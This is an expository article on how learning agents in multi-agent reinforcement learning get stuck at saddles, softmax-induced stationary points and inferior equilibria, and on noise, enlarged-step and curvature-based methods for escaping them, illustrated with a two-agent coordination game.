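# How learning agents escape saddle points and poor stationary points: modified update rules in multi-agent policy optimisation

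## Where learning agents get stuck

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or users sharing a wireless channel, learn by trial and error in one environment. At each step, every agent observes the current situation (the *state*) and picks an *action*. The actions together determine the reward and, usually with some randomness, the next state. Game theorists call this model a stochastic game; Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953.

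An agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each of its actions in every state. All the agents' policies together form the *joint policy*. Each agent chooses independently given the state, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. Most of the problems described below come from this product.

Cooperating agents have a *shared objective*, a number $J$ that depends on their joint policy and that they all try to raise. Usually $J$ is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The *policy gradient* is the list of slopes of $J$ with respect to the numbers that define a policy, and it gives the direction of small policy changes that raises $J$ fastest. In *gradient play*, all agents simultaneously follow the gradients of their own objectives with respect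 to their own policies. If a step would take a probability below 0 or above 1, the rule puts it back at the nearest permitted value.

For policies that store the action probabilities directly, the slope has a simple form, which Zhang, Ren and Li (2022), in *Gradient Play in Stochastic Games*, use as their starting point:

$$\text{slope of } J_i \text{ for action } a \text{ in state } s \;=\; \frac{\overline{Q}_i(s,a)\cdot d_\theta(s)}{1-\gamma}$$

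The left side is the rate at which agent $i$'s objective $J_i$ changes with its probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here $\theta$ is the current joint policy, $d_\theta(s)$ measures how often that policy visits the state, and $\overline{Q}_i(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action averaged over what the other agents currently do. An agent therefore learns only how good its action is given the others' current policies. The gradient does not reflect any gain the action would bring if another agent changed its policy too.

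### The coordination game

A very small example is enough to show the consequences, and it will serve for every method in the sections to come. Two agents each choose action 0 or action 1, once, with no states to speak of. They both receive 1 if both choose action 1, 0 if both choose action 0, and −1 if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two agents choose action 1. Then

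$$J = xy - x(1-y) - y(1-x) = 3xy - x - y.$$

The slope is $3y-1$ for the first agent and $3x-1$ for the second, so each agent should move toward action 1 exactly when the other plays it more than a third of the time.

A *first-order stationary point* is a joint policy at which no agent can raise its objective to first order by making a small change to its own policy. Gradient play stops at such points. In the interior of the square of possible $(x,y)$, both slopes must be zero, which happens only at $(1/3, 1/3)$. On the boundary, a stationary point can have nonzero slopes. At $(0,0)$ both slopes are −1, so each agent's update would lower a probability that is already 0. At $(1,1)$ both slopes are 2, so each update would raise a probability that is already 1.

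A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, however large the change. It is *strict* if every such change lowers that agent's payoff. Both corners are strict equilibria, because an agent that switches actions alone loses 1 at $(0,0)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$. The point $(1/3,1/3)$ is also an equilibrium, but it is not strict because each agent is indifferent between its two actions. Game theorists call it *fully mixed* because every action has positive probability.

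A *strict local optimum* is a joint policy that is better than every other joint policy close to it. Writing $J = x(3y-1) - y$ shows that $J$ is negative at every point with $y < 1/3$ except $(0,0)$, where $J = 0$. So $(0,0)$ is a strict local optimum, although $J = 1$ at $(1,1)$.

The middle point is a different matter. Rewriting the objective around it gives

$$J = -\tfrac{1}{3} + 3\left(x-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(y-\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

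If both agents raise their probabilities, or both lower them, the product is positive and $J$ goes up. If they move in opposite directions, $J$ goes down. The matrix of second derivatives (the *Hessian*) has eigenvalues +3 and −3, which are the curvatures along the two diagonals. A stationary point with at least one direction of upward curvature is a *strict saddle*. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition for minimisation, where the signs are reversed.

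| Joint policy $(x,y)$ | $J$ | Slopes | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) | strict equilibrium, best overall |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | strict equilibrium, strict local optimum, not the best |
| (1/3, 1/3) | −1/3 | (0, 0) | fully mixed equilibrium, strict saddle |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 2) and (2, −1) | not an equilibrium |

Under gradient play with small steps, the sum $x+y$ moves away from 2/3 and the difference $x-y$ shrinks. Agents that start above the line $x+y=2/3$ therefore end at $(1,1)$, those that start below it end at $(0,0)$, and only those that start exactly on it end at the saddle. The region below the line has area 2/9, so about 22% of uniformly random starts end at the worse corner, $(0,0)$. This share grows with the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty is $m$ instead of 1, the saddle is at $m/(1+2m)$ for each agent and the share of starts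 that end at $(0,0)$ is $2m^2/(1+2m)^2$, which is about 45% at $m=10$.

The dividing line also depends on the learning rule. Under *replicator dynamics*, a rule from evolutionary game theory, the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average. The boundary in the coordination game is then the curve $1 - 2(x+y) + x^2 + xy + y^2 = 0$, and about 26% of starting points lead to the worse corner. A pair that starts at $(0.6, 0.1)$ reaches the better corner under gradient play and the worse one under replicator dynamics. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) plots the same layout for a coordination game with payoffs 1 and 3, with a curve leading into the mixed equilibrium and separating the two regions of attraction. Exact maps like these are usually available only for small games. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence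 to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a test, computed from the payoffs, for whether a start will reach a given equilibrium. The test covers the whole region of attraction when each agent has two actions, but generally only part of it when they have three or more.

A single controller choosing both actions would not get stuck this way. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse the same landscape with every payoff raised by 1. They point out that if a controller picks probabilities for *pairs* of actions, the objective is linear and has no inferior local optimum. In the coordination game, such a controller could play "both 1" with probability $t$ and "both 0" otherwise, which gives $J = t$ and improves from the first step. Independent agents who each play action 1 with probability $t$ sometimes mismatch,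 so they get $J = 3t^2 - 2t$. This is negative until $t$ passes 2/3, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe the better corner, where both agents always play 1, as "invisible to a single-agent gradient".

### What is known about the stopping points

The coordination game has three stationary points, and all three are Nash equilibria. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that first-order stationary points and Nash equilibria are the same whenever the policy parameters are the action probabilities themselves and every joint policy has a positive chance of visiting every state. The proofs are in the longer version of their paper, *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021).

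One direction is easy, because an agent that cannot gain by any change cannot gain by a small one. The other direction is more surprising, since $J$ is in general not concave even in one agent's own policy, and a small step that gains nothing might hide a large step that gains a lot. The argument runs through an inequality called *gradient domination*:

$$J_i(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}) - J_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d_{\theta'}(s)}{d_\theta(s)} \;\cdot\; \max_{\bar\theta_i}\, (\bar\theta_i - \theta_i)^\top \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta)$$

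The left side is the gain from any change by agent $i$, with the other agents' policies $\theta_{-i}$ held fixed. This gain equals a sum over states of the advantage of the new actions, weighted by how often the *new* policy visits each state. Using the *old* policy's visit frequencies instead gives an upper bound: the best first-order gain available to the agent, multiplied by the largest ratio of new to old frequencies. If the best first-order gain is zero and the ratio is finite, the agent cannot gain from any change. Under the same condition on the ratio, every stationary point is a global optimum when there is only one agent. With several agents, the inequality holds only while the others' policies are fixed, so it guarantees only that a stationary point is an equilibrium.

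*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) contains a separate proof of the equivalence for games that end at a random time.

Two conditions matter here. The first is that the current policy must visit every state that a better policy would use. Otherwise, the ratio is infinite and the inequality holds trivially. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) reports simulations in which missing a single state is enough to create inferior stationary points, even though the agents observe everything.

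Observation is the other. Zhang, Shi and colleagues construct a game with one active agent that cannot see which of three hidden states, L, M or R, the system is in. It earns 1 whenever the state is L or R. Choosing "left" moves the system one place to the left and "right" one place to the right, and at either end the matching choice keeps it there. If the agent picks "left" with probability $p$, the long-run average reward is

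$$J(p) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{-1}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ the slope is zero and $J = 2/3$, but this stationary point is not an equilibrium, because the agent could get $10/13$ by moving alone to $p = 1/4$. The slope is zero because the agent cannot distinguish state L from state R, and on average the benefit of "left" in L exactly cancels its harm in R. The point is the worst available choice of $p$, so any small perturbation is enough for a learner to leave it. Better value estimates would not help, because the loss comes from the restriction on the policy.

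Learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium get stuck there. Zhang, Ren and Li show that gradient play then reaches the equilibrium exactly, in finitely many steps. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest first-order loss from switching to another action at the equilibrium, taken over all agents and states. For each agent and state, add up the gaps between current and equilibrium probabilities over all actions, and let the distance be the largest of these sums. With step size $\eta$, every step cuts the distance by at least $\eta\Delta/2$ until it reaches zero. For example, suppose each agent in the coordination game moves its probability by 0.1 times its slope. From $(0.2, 0.2)$, both probabilities pass through 0.16, 0.108 and about 0.04, and the pair reaches $(0,0)$ at the fourth step. From $(0.4, 0.4)$, it reaches $(1,1)$ at the ninth.

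The guaranteed radius is very cautious, though:

$$\frac{\Delta(1-\gamma)^3}{8\,n\,|\mathcal S|\sum_i|\mathcal A_i|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states and $|\mathcal A_i|$ the number of actions of agent $i$. For the worse corner of the coordination game, with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1 as the theorem requires, the guarantee covers only the region where both starting probabilities are below 1/256. The true region extends to 1/3 along the diagonal. A larger $\Delta$ does mean a stronger pull, as the formula implies.

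Zhang, Ren and Li tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by betraying the other although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Both agents saw a noisy signal of whether they had cooperated in the previous round. Their initial probabilities of cooperating after cooperation were drawn at random between 0.6 and 1. The share of runs that settled on the equilibrium in which cooperation continues was 48% when the signal was wrong 10% of the time, 66% at 5% error and 77% at 1% error, while $\Delta$ rose almost sixfold.

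When agents' goals conflict, gradient play is not guaranteed to converge in general and may cycle. Stronger guarantees hold in a *potential game*, where changes in one function $\Phi$ match each agent's gain from a unilateral change. The simplest case is a shared objective, with $\Phi = J$. Gradient play is then gradient ascent on $\Phi$, and Zhang, Ren and Li prove that the largest gain any agent could still make alone tends to zero. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, while the bound for a central controller grows with the product. However, the controller reaches a global optimum, while the independent agents reach only some equilibrium.

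About which equilibrium, they prove two things for potential games whose $\Phi$ is not constant:

- A joint policy is a strict Nash equilibrium if and only if it is a strict local maximum of $\Phi$.
- Every fully mixed Nash equilibrium is a saddle of $\Phi$, in the sense that joint policies arbitrarily close to it have higher $\Phi$.

The proof of the second statement takes the smallest group of agents that could gain by changing together, and shows that a joint change of size $\eta$ raises $\Phi$ by an amount proportional to $\eta$ to the power of the group's size. The size of this group matters for escape. In the coordination game two agents must move together, and the gain is $3\eta^2$ when both probabilities rise by $\eta$. If three must move, the gain is cubic, the curvature is zero in every direction, and the saddle is not strict.

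For example, suppose three agents share a reward of 1 if an odd number of them choose action 1, and −1 otherwise. If they choose action 1 with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$, their expected reward is $J = (2x-1)(2y-1)(2z-1)$. At $(1/2,1/2,1/2)$ all first and second derivatives are zero, but the agents can increase $J$ if all three change their probabilities together.

Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) prove in *Regular Potential Games* that almost all one-shot games with identical payoffs have a finite, odd number of equilibria (the coordination game has three). They also prove that in these games the Hessian at a fully mixed equilibrium is non-singular, meaning it has no zero eigenvalues. The objective is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so the diagonal of the Hessian is zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Since none of them is zero, at least one must be positive, so in almost every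 such game a fully mixed equilibrium is a strict saddle. The odd-number game, which has whole lines of equilibria, is one of the exceptions.

*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that in potential games with continuous actions, every local optimum of the potential function is a local Nash equilibrium, but a continuum of these games have Nash equilibria at strict saddle points.

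Zhang, Ren and Li acknowledge that the classification does not cover equilibria that are neither strict nor fully mixed. Without the mismatch penalty, the coordination game has $J = xy$, and $(0,0)$ becomes such an equilibrium. Neither agent gains or loses by moving alone, but a joint move would increase $J$. Ties of this kind are common when there are many states, and they need separate treatment.

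Convergence to an equilibrium guarantees little about total reward. In another experiment from the same paper, two agents each join one of two networks. They earn 2 per step when both are in the better network, 1 when both are in the other, and 0 when they are apart. The game has 13 strict equilibria. When started near a fully mixed equilibrium, gradient play moved away from it, as the theorem predicts. In every run from a random start, the amount an agent could gain by changing only its own policy fell to zero, but the runs ended with clearly different total rewards.

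### Three kinds of undesirable point

"Stuck" thus covers situations that have little in common. One is the saddle, such as $(1/3,1/3)$. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough step and a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, so exact learners eventually leave, although they may linger for a very long time. They may also leave in the wrong direction, since in the coordination game a random push from the saddle is as likely to send the pair to $(0,0)$ as to $(1,1)$.

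Another kind of stationary point appears under the *softmax parameterisation*, which most practical systems use because it computes action probabilities from exponentiated scores and so needs no projection. The slope with respect to an action's score is multiplied by that action's probability, which approaches zero for the unchosen actions as a policy becomes deterministic. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* that every deterministic joint policy is therefore stationary, even if it is not an equilibrium. In the coordination game, this makes the two mismatched corners, where $J=-1$, stationary. Near one of them, at $(0.99, 0.01)$, the slopes with respect to the probabilities are −0.97 and 1.97, but the slopes with respect to the scores are about −0.0096 and 0.0195, roughly a hundred times smaller.

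The last kind is a strict local optimum that is worse than another one, here $(0,0)$. It is an equilibrium, and the gradient is accurate, strong and points back into the corner.

A method that escapes one of these points may not escape the others. A tiny random disturbance is enough at the saddle, because gradient updates amplify it. At the worse corner, gradient updates undo the same disturbance. If the pair is moved to $(0.1,0.1)$, it returns to $(0,0)$ after two steps of size 0.1. Near a mismatched softmax corner, noise of 0.1 in a score shifts a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. A mild penalty on extreme probabilities restores the missing gradient at that softmax corner, but at $(0,0)$ it only moves the inferior optimum slightly inward.

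The coordination game also shows how hard the last kind is to escape. Any continuous path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ must cross the line $x+y=2/3$. The highest value of $J$ on that line is −1/3, at the saddle, so agents that accept only improvements never cross it. To reach $(1,1)$, they have to tolerate a loss of at least 1/3 on the way, switch together in a single jump, or learn from an objective other than $J$.

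## Noise and enlarged steps near a saddle

Of the three kinds of undesirable point, the saddle is the one that a small disturbance can cure. With a shared objective, one function governs every agent's update. Each agent differentiates $J$ with respect to its own probabilities, and these slopes side by side make up the complete gradient of $J$. The projection splits in the same way, because the nearest permitted joint policy consists of each agent's own nearest permitted policy. If all agents move at the same time with the same step size $\eta$, gradient play is therefore a single update,

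$$\theta \leftarrow \text{Proj}\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)\big),$$

and theorems about gradient ascent on one function apply to the team. (When goals differ, the slopes need not form the gradient of any function, and the argument fails at this first step.)

The agents can escape the saddle with different step sizes. In the coordination game, a deviation from the saddle grows by a factor of $1+3\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$ per update, where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the agents' step sizes. Agents with step sizes 0.04 and 0.0025 therefore leave as fast as two agents that both use 0.01.

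### Why a random start almost never ends at a saddle

The two probabilities can be written as $x = \tfrac13 + s + d$ and $y = \tfrac13 + s - d$. Each update multiplies $s$ by $1+3\eta$ and $d$ by $1-3\eta$. The pair reaches the saddle only if it starts on the dividing line $x+y=2/3$, where $s=0$. A line has no area, so a random start lies on it with probability zero.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, prove the same for smooth functions in general. For maximisation, the argument runs as follows:

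1. Treat one update as a map $g(\theta)=\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$. The stationary points are the points that $g$ leaves in place.
2. Near a stationary point, $g$ multiplies small deviations by the matrix $I+\eta H$, where $H$ is the Hessian. At a strict saddle, $H$ has a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$, so deviations along its eigenvector grow by a factor of $1+\eta\lambda$ at every step.
3. The *stable manifold theorem*, a classical result about repeated maps, gives each saddle a neighbourhood with a special property. Any sequence of updates that stays inside it forever lies on a smooth surface with at least one dimension fewer than the whole space. Such a surface has zero volume.
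4. A sequence that converges to the saddle must at some step $T$ enter this neighbourhood for good. Its starting point is then one of those that $T$ updates carry onto the surface.
5. Let $L$ be the largest curvature, in absolute value, anywhere. If $\eta<1/L$, the matrix $I+\eta H$ is invertible everywhere, so $g$ cannot flatten a region with volume onto a surface. For each $T$, the starts found in step 4 therefore have zero total volume.
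6. Countably many neighbourhoods cover all the strict saddles, and $T$ takes countably many values. A countable union of sets with zero volume still has zero volume.

The proof also covers sequential updates, where each agent moves after seeing the previous agent's change. In the coordination game with $\eta=0.01$, updating sequentially makes the deviation grow by about 3.05% per round instead of 3%.

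The condition $\eta<1/L$ means $\eta<1/3$ in the coordination game. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) relaxes it to $\eta<2/L$, provided that the set of points where $I+\eta H$ is singular has zero volume and contains no saddle. In the coordination game the determinant is $1-9\eta^2$ everywhere, so this requirement fails only at $\eta=1/3$, where a single step moves the points of the line near the saddle onto the saddle.

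Step 5 needs an unbounded parameter space, such as that of softmax scores. Probabilities are bounded, and projection can map a whole region onto the boundary. The bounds can also make the general problem computationally hard. The conclusion still holds in the coordination game with small steps, because clipping affects only pairs already converging to a corner.

Agents that estimate gradients from samples do not need a random start to avoid strict saddles. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that noisy gradient descent avoids strict saddles, including connected sets of them, with probability 1. Such sets occur in team games. In the odd-number game of the previous section, every joint policy with $x=y=1/2$ is stationary for any $z$, and is a strict saddle when $z\neq 1/2$.

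### How long the escape takes

Agents with probability zero of staying at a saddle forever can still stay near it for a very long time. With $\eta=0.01$, a deviation $s$ grows by 3% per step. If $s$ starts at size 0.000001, the pair needs about 430 steps to reach $(0,0)$, or 454 to reach $(1,1)$. If it starts at 0.001, they need 197 and 220. The objective hardly changes for most of that time. After 300 steps from the smaller deviation, $J$ has risen by only 0.00015, so anyone watching the reward would probably conclude that learning had finished.

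A few hundred steps is not a serious delay, but delays at successive saddles can compound. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, construct a smooth function of $d$ variables on which plain gradient descent passes close to $d$ saddles in turn. Gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in $d$ to get near a local minimum of this function when it starts from a uniformly random point in a cube.

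An example with invented rates illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a learner leaves each saddle along a different coordinate, which grows by 3% per step at that saddle but shrinks by 10% per step at all earlier ones. While the learner is leaving the first saddle, the coordinate it needs to leave the second shrinks towards zero. Each escape therefore takes about 4.6 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 200 steps, the tenth takes about 170 million.

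### Random perturbation when the gradient is small

A random push replaces the deviation that has shrunk away. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analysed a rule of this kind, *perturbed gradient descent*. For a team raising $J$, each step goes as follows:

- Compute the gradient of $J$ at the current joint policy.
- If the gradient is shorter than a threshold, and enough steps have passed since the last push, move the joint policy to a random point within a small distance $r$.
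- Take an ordinary gradient step.

The waiting period gives each push time to grow before the next one.

The rule aims at an approximate *second-order stationary point*, a joint policy with

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla^2 J(\theta)\big) \le \sqrt{\rho\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $\rho$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes between policies. The first inequality alone defines an approximate first-order stationary point. The second allows at most slight upward curvature, so it rules out strict saddles once $\epsilon$ is small enough. If every saddle is strict, the exact second-order stationary points ($\epsilon=0$) are the local optima.

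Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* that, with exact gradients, the perturbed method needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. Plain gradient descent needs the same number to reach a first-order point, up to factors logarithmic in the number of parameters and the accuracy. The perturbed method therefore takes only polynomial time on Du and colleagues' function.

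The proof combines two facts. First, if $J$ rises little over $t$ steps, the policy cannot have moved far, because the distance is at most $\sqrt{2\eta t\cdot\text{rise}}$. Second, if two starts near the saddle differ only along the escape direction, the gap between them grows exponentially, so they cannot both stay close, and at least one of them raises $J$ substantially. The starts that fail to escape therefore form a very thin slab, and a random push seldom lands in it. In the coordination game, a push drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 0.01 has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving $s$ below 0.000001. A typical push leaves $s$ near 0.003, from which the policy reaches a corner in 160 to 185 steps.

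The trigger is hard to use in a team because an agent cannot tell from its own slope whether the whole team has stopped. At $(1/3,\,0.8)$, for example, the second agent's slope is zero while the first agent's is 1.4. The 2019 version avoids this problem by adding a little Gaussian noise at every step. The noise only needs light tails and some variance in every direction, and it has both when each agent draws its own noise independently. In the coordination game, one noisy agent is enough. Pushing only $x$ by 0.001 gives $s=0.0005$ and takes 23 more steps than pushing both.

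### Periodically enlarged steps

Agents that learn from sampled rewards already have noise in their gradients. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, amplify that noise instead of adding more. Their method is for a single agent, and each iteration has three parts:

1. Run the policy for a random number of steps $T$, drawn so that the final state and action are a fair sample of the discounted future.
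2. From there, run it for a second random length and add up the rewards, with a discount of $\gamma^{t/2}$ on the reward $t$ steps ahead. The total $\hat Q$ is an unbiased estimate of the action's long-run value. Stopping at a fixed length, as most implementations do, biases the estimate.
3. Form the gradient estimate $g_k = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\hat Q\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_T\mid s_T)$ and update $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha g_k$. Every $k_{\text{thre}}$ iterations, record the current policy and use a larger step size $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$.

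At a saddle the true gradient is zero but individual gradient samples are not, so an occasional large step moves the policy some distance away, and the small steps that follow let the deviation grow. The algorithm finally returns one of the recorded policies at random.

This works only if the samples vary along the escape direction. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues guarantee it with assumptions on the reward and the policy. Rewards must be bounded and either all strictly positive or all strictly negative, so that $\hat Q$ is never close to zero. The first and second derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta$ must stay bounded, and the second must change smoothly with $\theta$. The *Fisher information matrix*, which is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta^\top$, must be positive definite. It measures how much a change in each parameter alters the agent's behaviour.

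The reward condition is mild, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal. In the coordination game, if each agent uses a single score for action 1, its sampled slope at the saddle is the reward times the difference between its action (0 or 1) and 1/3. Along the escape direction, the mean square of this sample is 0.12 with the original rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Adding 2 to every reward raises it to 1.3. The original rewards break the sign condition and still supply noise, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The shift also makes the gradient noisier everywhere else, which the paper addresses with variants that subtract an estimate of the state's average value.

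With probability $1-\delta$, the method returns an approximate second-order stationary point after a number of iterations proportional to $\epsilon^{-9}$, up to logarithms. The unmodified method brings the gradient norm below $\epsilon$ in $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations ($\epsilon^{-2}$ for the squared norm). Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of iterations by 10,000 without the enlarged steps and by a billion with them. The difference comes from the step sizes used in the proof. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the ordinary step is about 0.00003 and the enlarged step 0.01, with 100,000 iterations between enlarged steps. An earlier theorem on general noisy gradients gave a faster rate, but Zhang, Koppel and colleagues found an error in its proof, which was later corrected.

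The experiment used a simulated pendulum that the agent must swing upright, with 30 runs per method. The method with enlarged steps earned more than both REINFORCE, the standard sampled policy gradient that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, and its own version without enlarged steps. Adding 10 to every reward, so that some became positive and others stayed negative, lowered the enlarged-step method's return and made it vary more between runs. These results fit the theory, but they are only indirect evidence about saddles, because the experiment compared returns and larger steps can help for other reasons. It also tested only one task with one agent.

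### Cheaper routes to the same kind of point

Enlarged steps are not necessary for a second-order guarantee. Yang, Zheng and Pan (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, prove that ordinary policy gradient with a small constant step reaches such a point in about $\epsilon^{-4.5}$ iterations. They assume that the Fisher matrix is invertible, and that every policy has a sizeable gradient, has clear upward curvature, or lies near a local optimum around which $J$ is strongly concave. The second assumption is the strict-saddle property.

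Other methods estimate the curvature directly. Sun, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization*, choose each change $h$ to maximise a local model of the objective,

$$g^\top h + \tfrac12 h^\top H h - \tfrac{M}{6}\|h\|^3,$$

where $g$ and $H$ are estimates of the gradient and Hessian and $M$ limits the length of the move. At the saddle of the coordination game $g$ is zero, and the best $h$ has length $6/M$ along the diagonal, so the pair leaves in one step without waiting for a deviation to grow. The model rates the two ends of the diagonal equally, so whether the pair heads for $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$ is still arbitrary. Using estimated curvature to correct old gradient estimates instead of starting afresh, the method reaches a second-order point with about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, against $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ for its predecessor. On the standard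 task of balancing a pole on a cart, it also earned more than that predecessor from the same number of samples.

| Method | Guaranteed end point | Cost | Factor for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | first-order stationary | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 |
| Enlarged steps (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues) | second-order stationary | $\epsilon^{-9}$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Small constant step (Yang and colleagues) | second-order stationary | $\epsilon^{-4.5}$ | about 32,000 |
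| Cubic model with corrected gradients (Sun and colleagues) | second-order stationary | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 |
| Sampled gradient play, several agents (*Gradient play in stochastic games*) | approximate Nash equilibrium | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 |

Only the last row covers several agents. Unlike in the other rows, $\epsilon$ there is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. This gain is zero at the saddle $(1/3,1/3)$, so the guarantee does not rule out stopping there.

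### What carries over to a team

The theorem of Zhang, Koppel and colleagues concerns one agent, but a team with a shared objective fits its assumptions if the joint policy is treated as that agent's policy. Agents choose actions independently given the state, so $\log\pi_\theta$ is a sum with one term per agent, and each agent can compute its own part of $g_k$ from its own action and the shared $\hat Q$. The joint Fisher matrix is block diagonal, with one block per agent, so it is positive definite whenever every block is. The agents must use the same random run lengths and enlarge their steps on the same schedule, which they can do with a shared random seed and a common clock.

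Adding noise should be more efficient for a team as well. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues prove that their gradient estimates are unbiased and bounded, and that the Hessian changes at a bounded rate. Jin and colleagues' 2019 theorem for noisy gradients requires little more. Together, these results suggest that adding Gaussian noise at every step reaches a second-order point in about $d\,\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations for $d$ parameters, with no condition on the sign of the rewards or on the Fisher matrix.

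Curvature methods are harder to distribute across agents. In the coordination game, $J$ is linear in each agent's own probability, so the Hessian that an agent could estimate alone is zero. The curvature that reveals the escape direction is all in the off-diagonal entry, which links the two agents. Estimating that entry means multiplying one agent's $\nabla\log\pi$ by the other's, so the agents have to exchange these vectors or send them to a central learner.

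Recent theory for several agents mostly lacks second-order guarantees. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that independent policy gradient is equivalent to joint policy gradient in its setting and derives convergence to first-order stationary points. The bounds reviewed in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), including one of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations with exact gradients, are for Nash equilibria. Even for one agent, *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) targets first-order points and studies how to reach them with $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples instead of REINFORCE's $\epsilon^{-4}$.

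Second-order guarantees matter more when the objective is not an expected sum of rewards. *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games* (2025) studies teams that seek a high average reward with low variance, and shows that a first-order stationary point can be an unstable saddle and not even a local Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose a single agent earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and maximises the mean minus the variance, which is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. At $p=0$ the slope is zero, so gradient ascent stays there, although the objective reaches 1 at $p=1$. A small increase in $p$ makes the slope positive, and gradient ascent then moves away from $p=0$.

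### Where the guarantee ends

These results guarantee a local optimum only if every saddle is strict. The centre of the odd-number game, $(1/2,1/2,1/2)$, has zero gradient and zero curvature, so it counts as a second-order stationary point and a method may stop there. Noise still moves the agents away, but slowly. With a step size of 0.01, agents whose probabilities all start 0.001 above 1/2 take about 12,500 updates to reach a corner, and agents that start 0.000001 above 1/2 take about 12.5 million. At the strict saddle of the coordination game, the same starts take about 200 and 430 updates. We cannot simply drop the strict-saddle assumption because, as Lee et al. (2016) note, testing whether a point with a highly degenerate Hessian is a local optimum is computationally hard in the worst case.

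Noise breaks some of the ties that the classification of equilibria leaves open, such as the one at $(0,0)$ in the game without the mismatch penalty, where $J=xy$. A random push works if it raises at least one agent's probability above zero, because $J$ then has a positive slope in the other agent's probability. This happens three times in four.

With softmax policies, the definition of an approximate second-order stationary point can include some of the worst joint policies. The mismatched joint policy $(0.99, 0.01)$ has $J=-0.97$, close to the lowest possible value. With respect to the scores, its gradient has length 0.0217 and its largest curvature is 0.019. Because $\rho$ is at least 0.25 in this game, the definition with $\epsilon=0.022$ allows a curvature of 0.074, so this joint policy qualifies. With a smaller $\epsilon$, the same happens at joint policies nearer the corner, because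 gradient and curvature both shrink as the policy approaches it.

The Fisher condition excludes this region, but it is restrictive. For an agent with one score, the Fisher information is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.22 at the saddle, 0.0099 at $x=0.99$, and tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues write that softmax policies easily satisfy their conditions. This is true only if the scores stay within a fixed range and none is redundant. If the agent has one score per action, one of them is redundant, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the policy unchanged.

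Noise is enough to escape every undesirable stationary point if they are all strict saddles. Some multi-agent problems come close to meeting this condition. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) studies methods that learn values for each agent's actions and combine them into a value for the team. A solution can fit the team's values perfectly and still be inconsistent, meaning that the agents' individually best actions do not form the best joint action. Under the paper's assumptions, every such solution is an unstable saddle of the learning process, and continued exploration moves the learner away from it.

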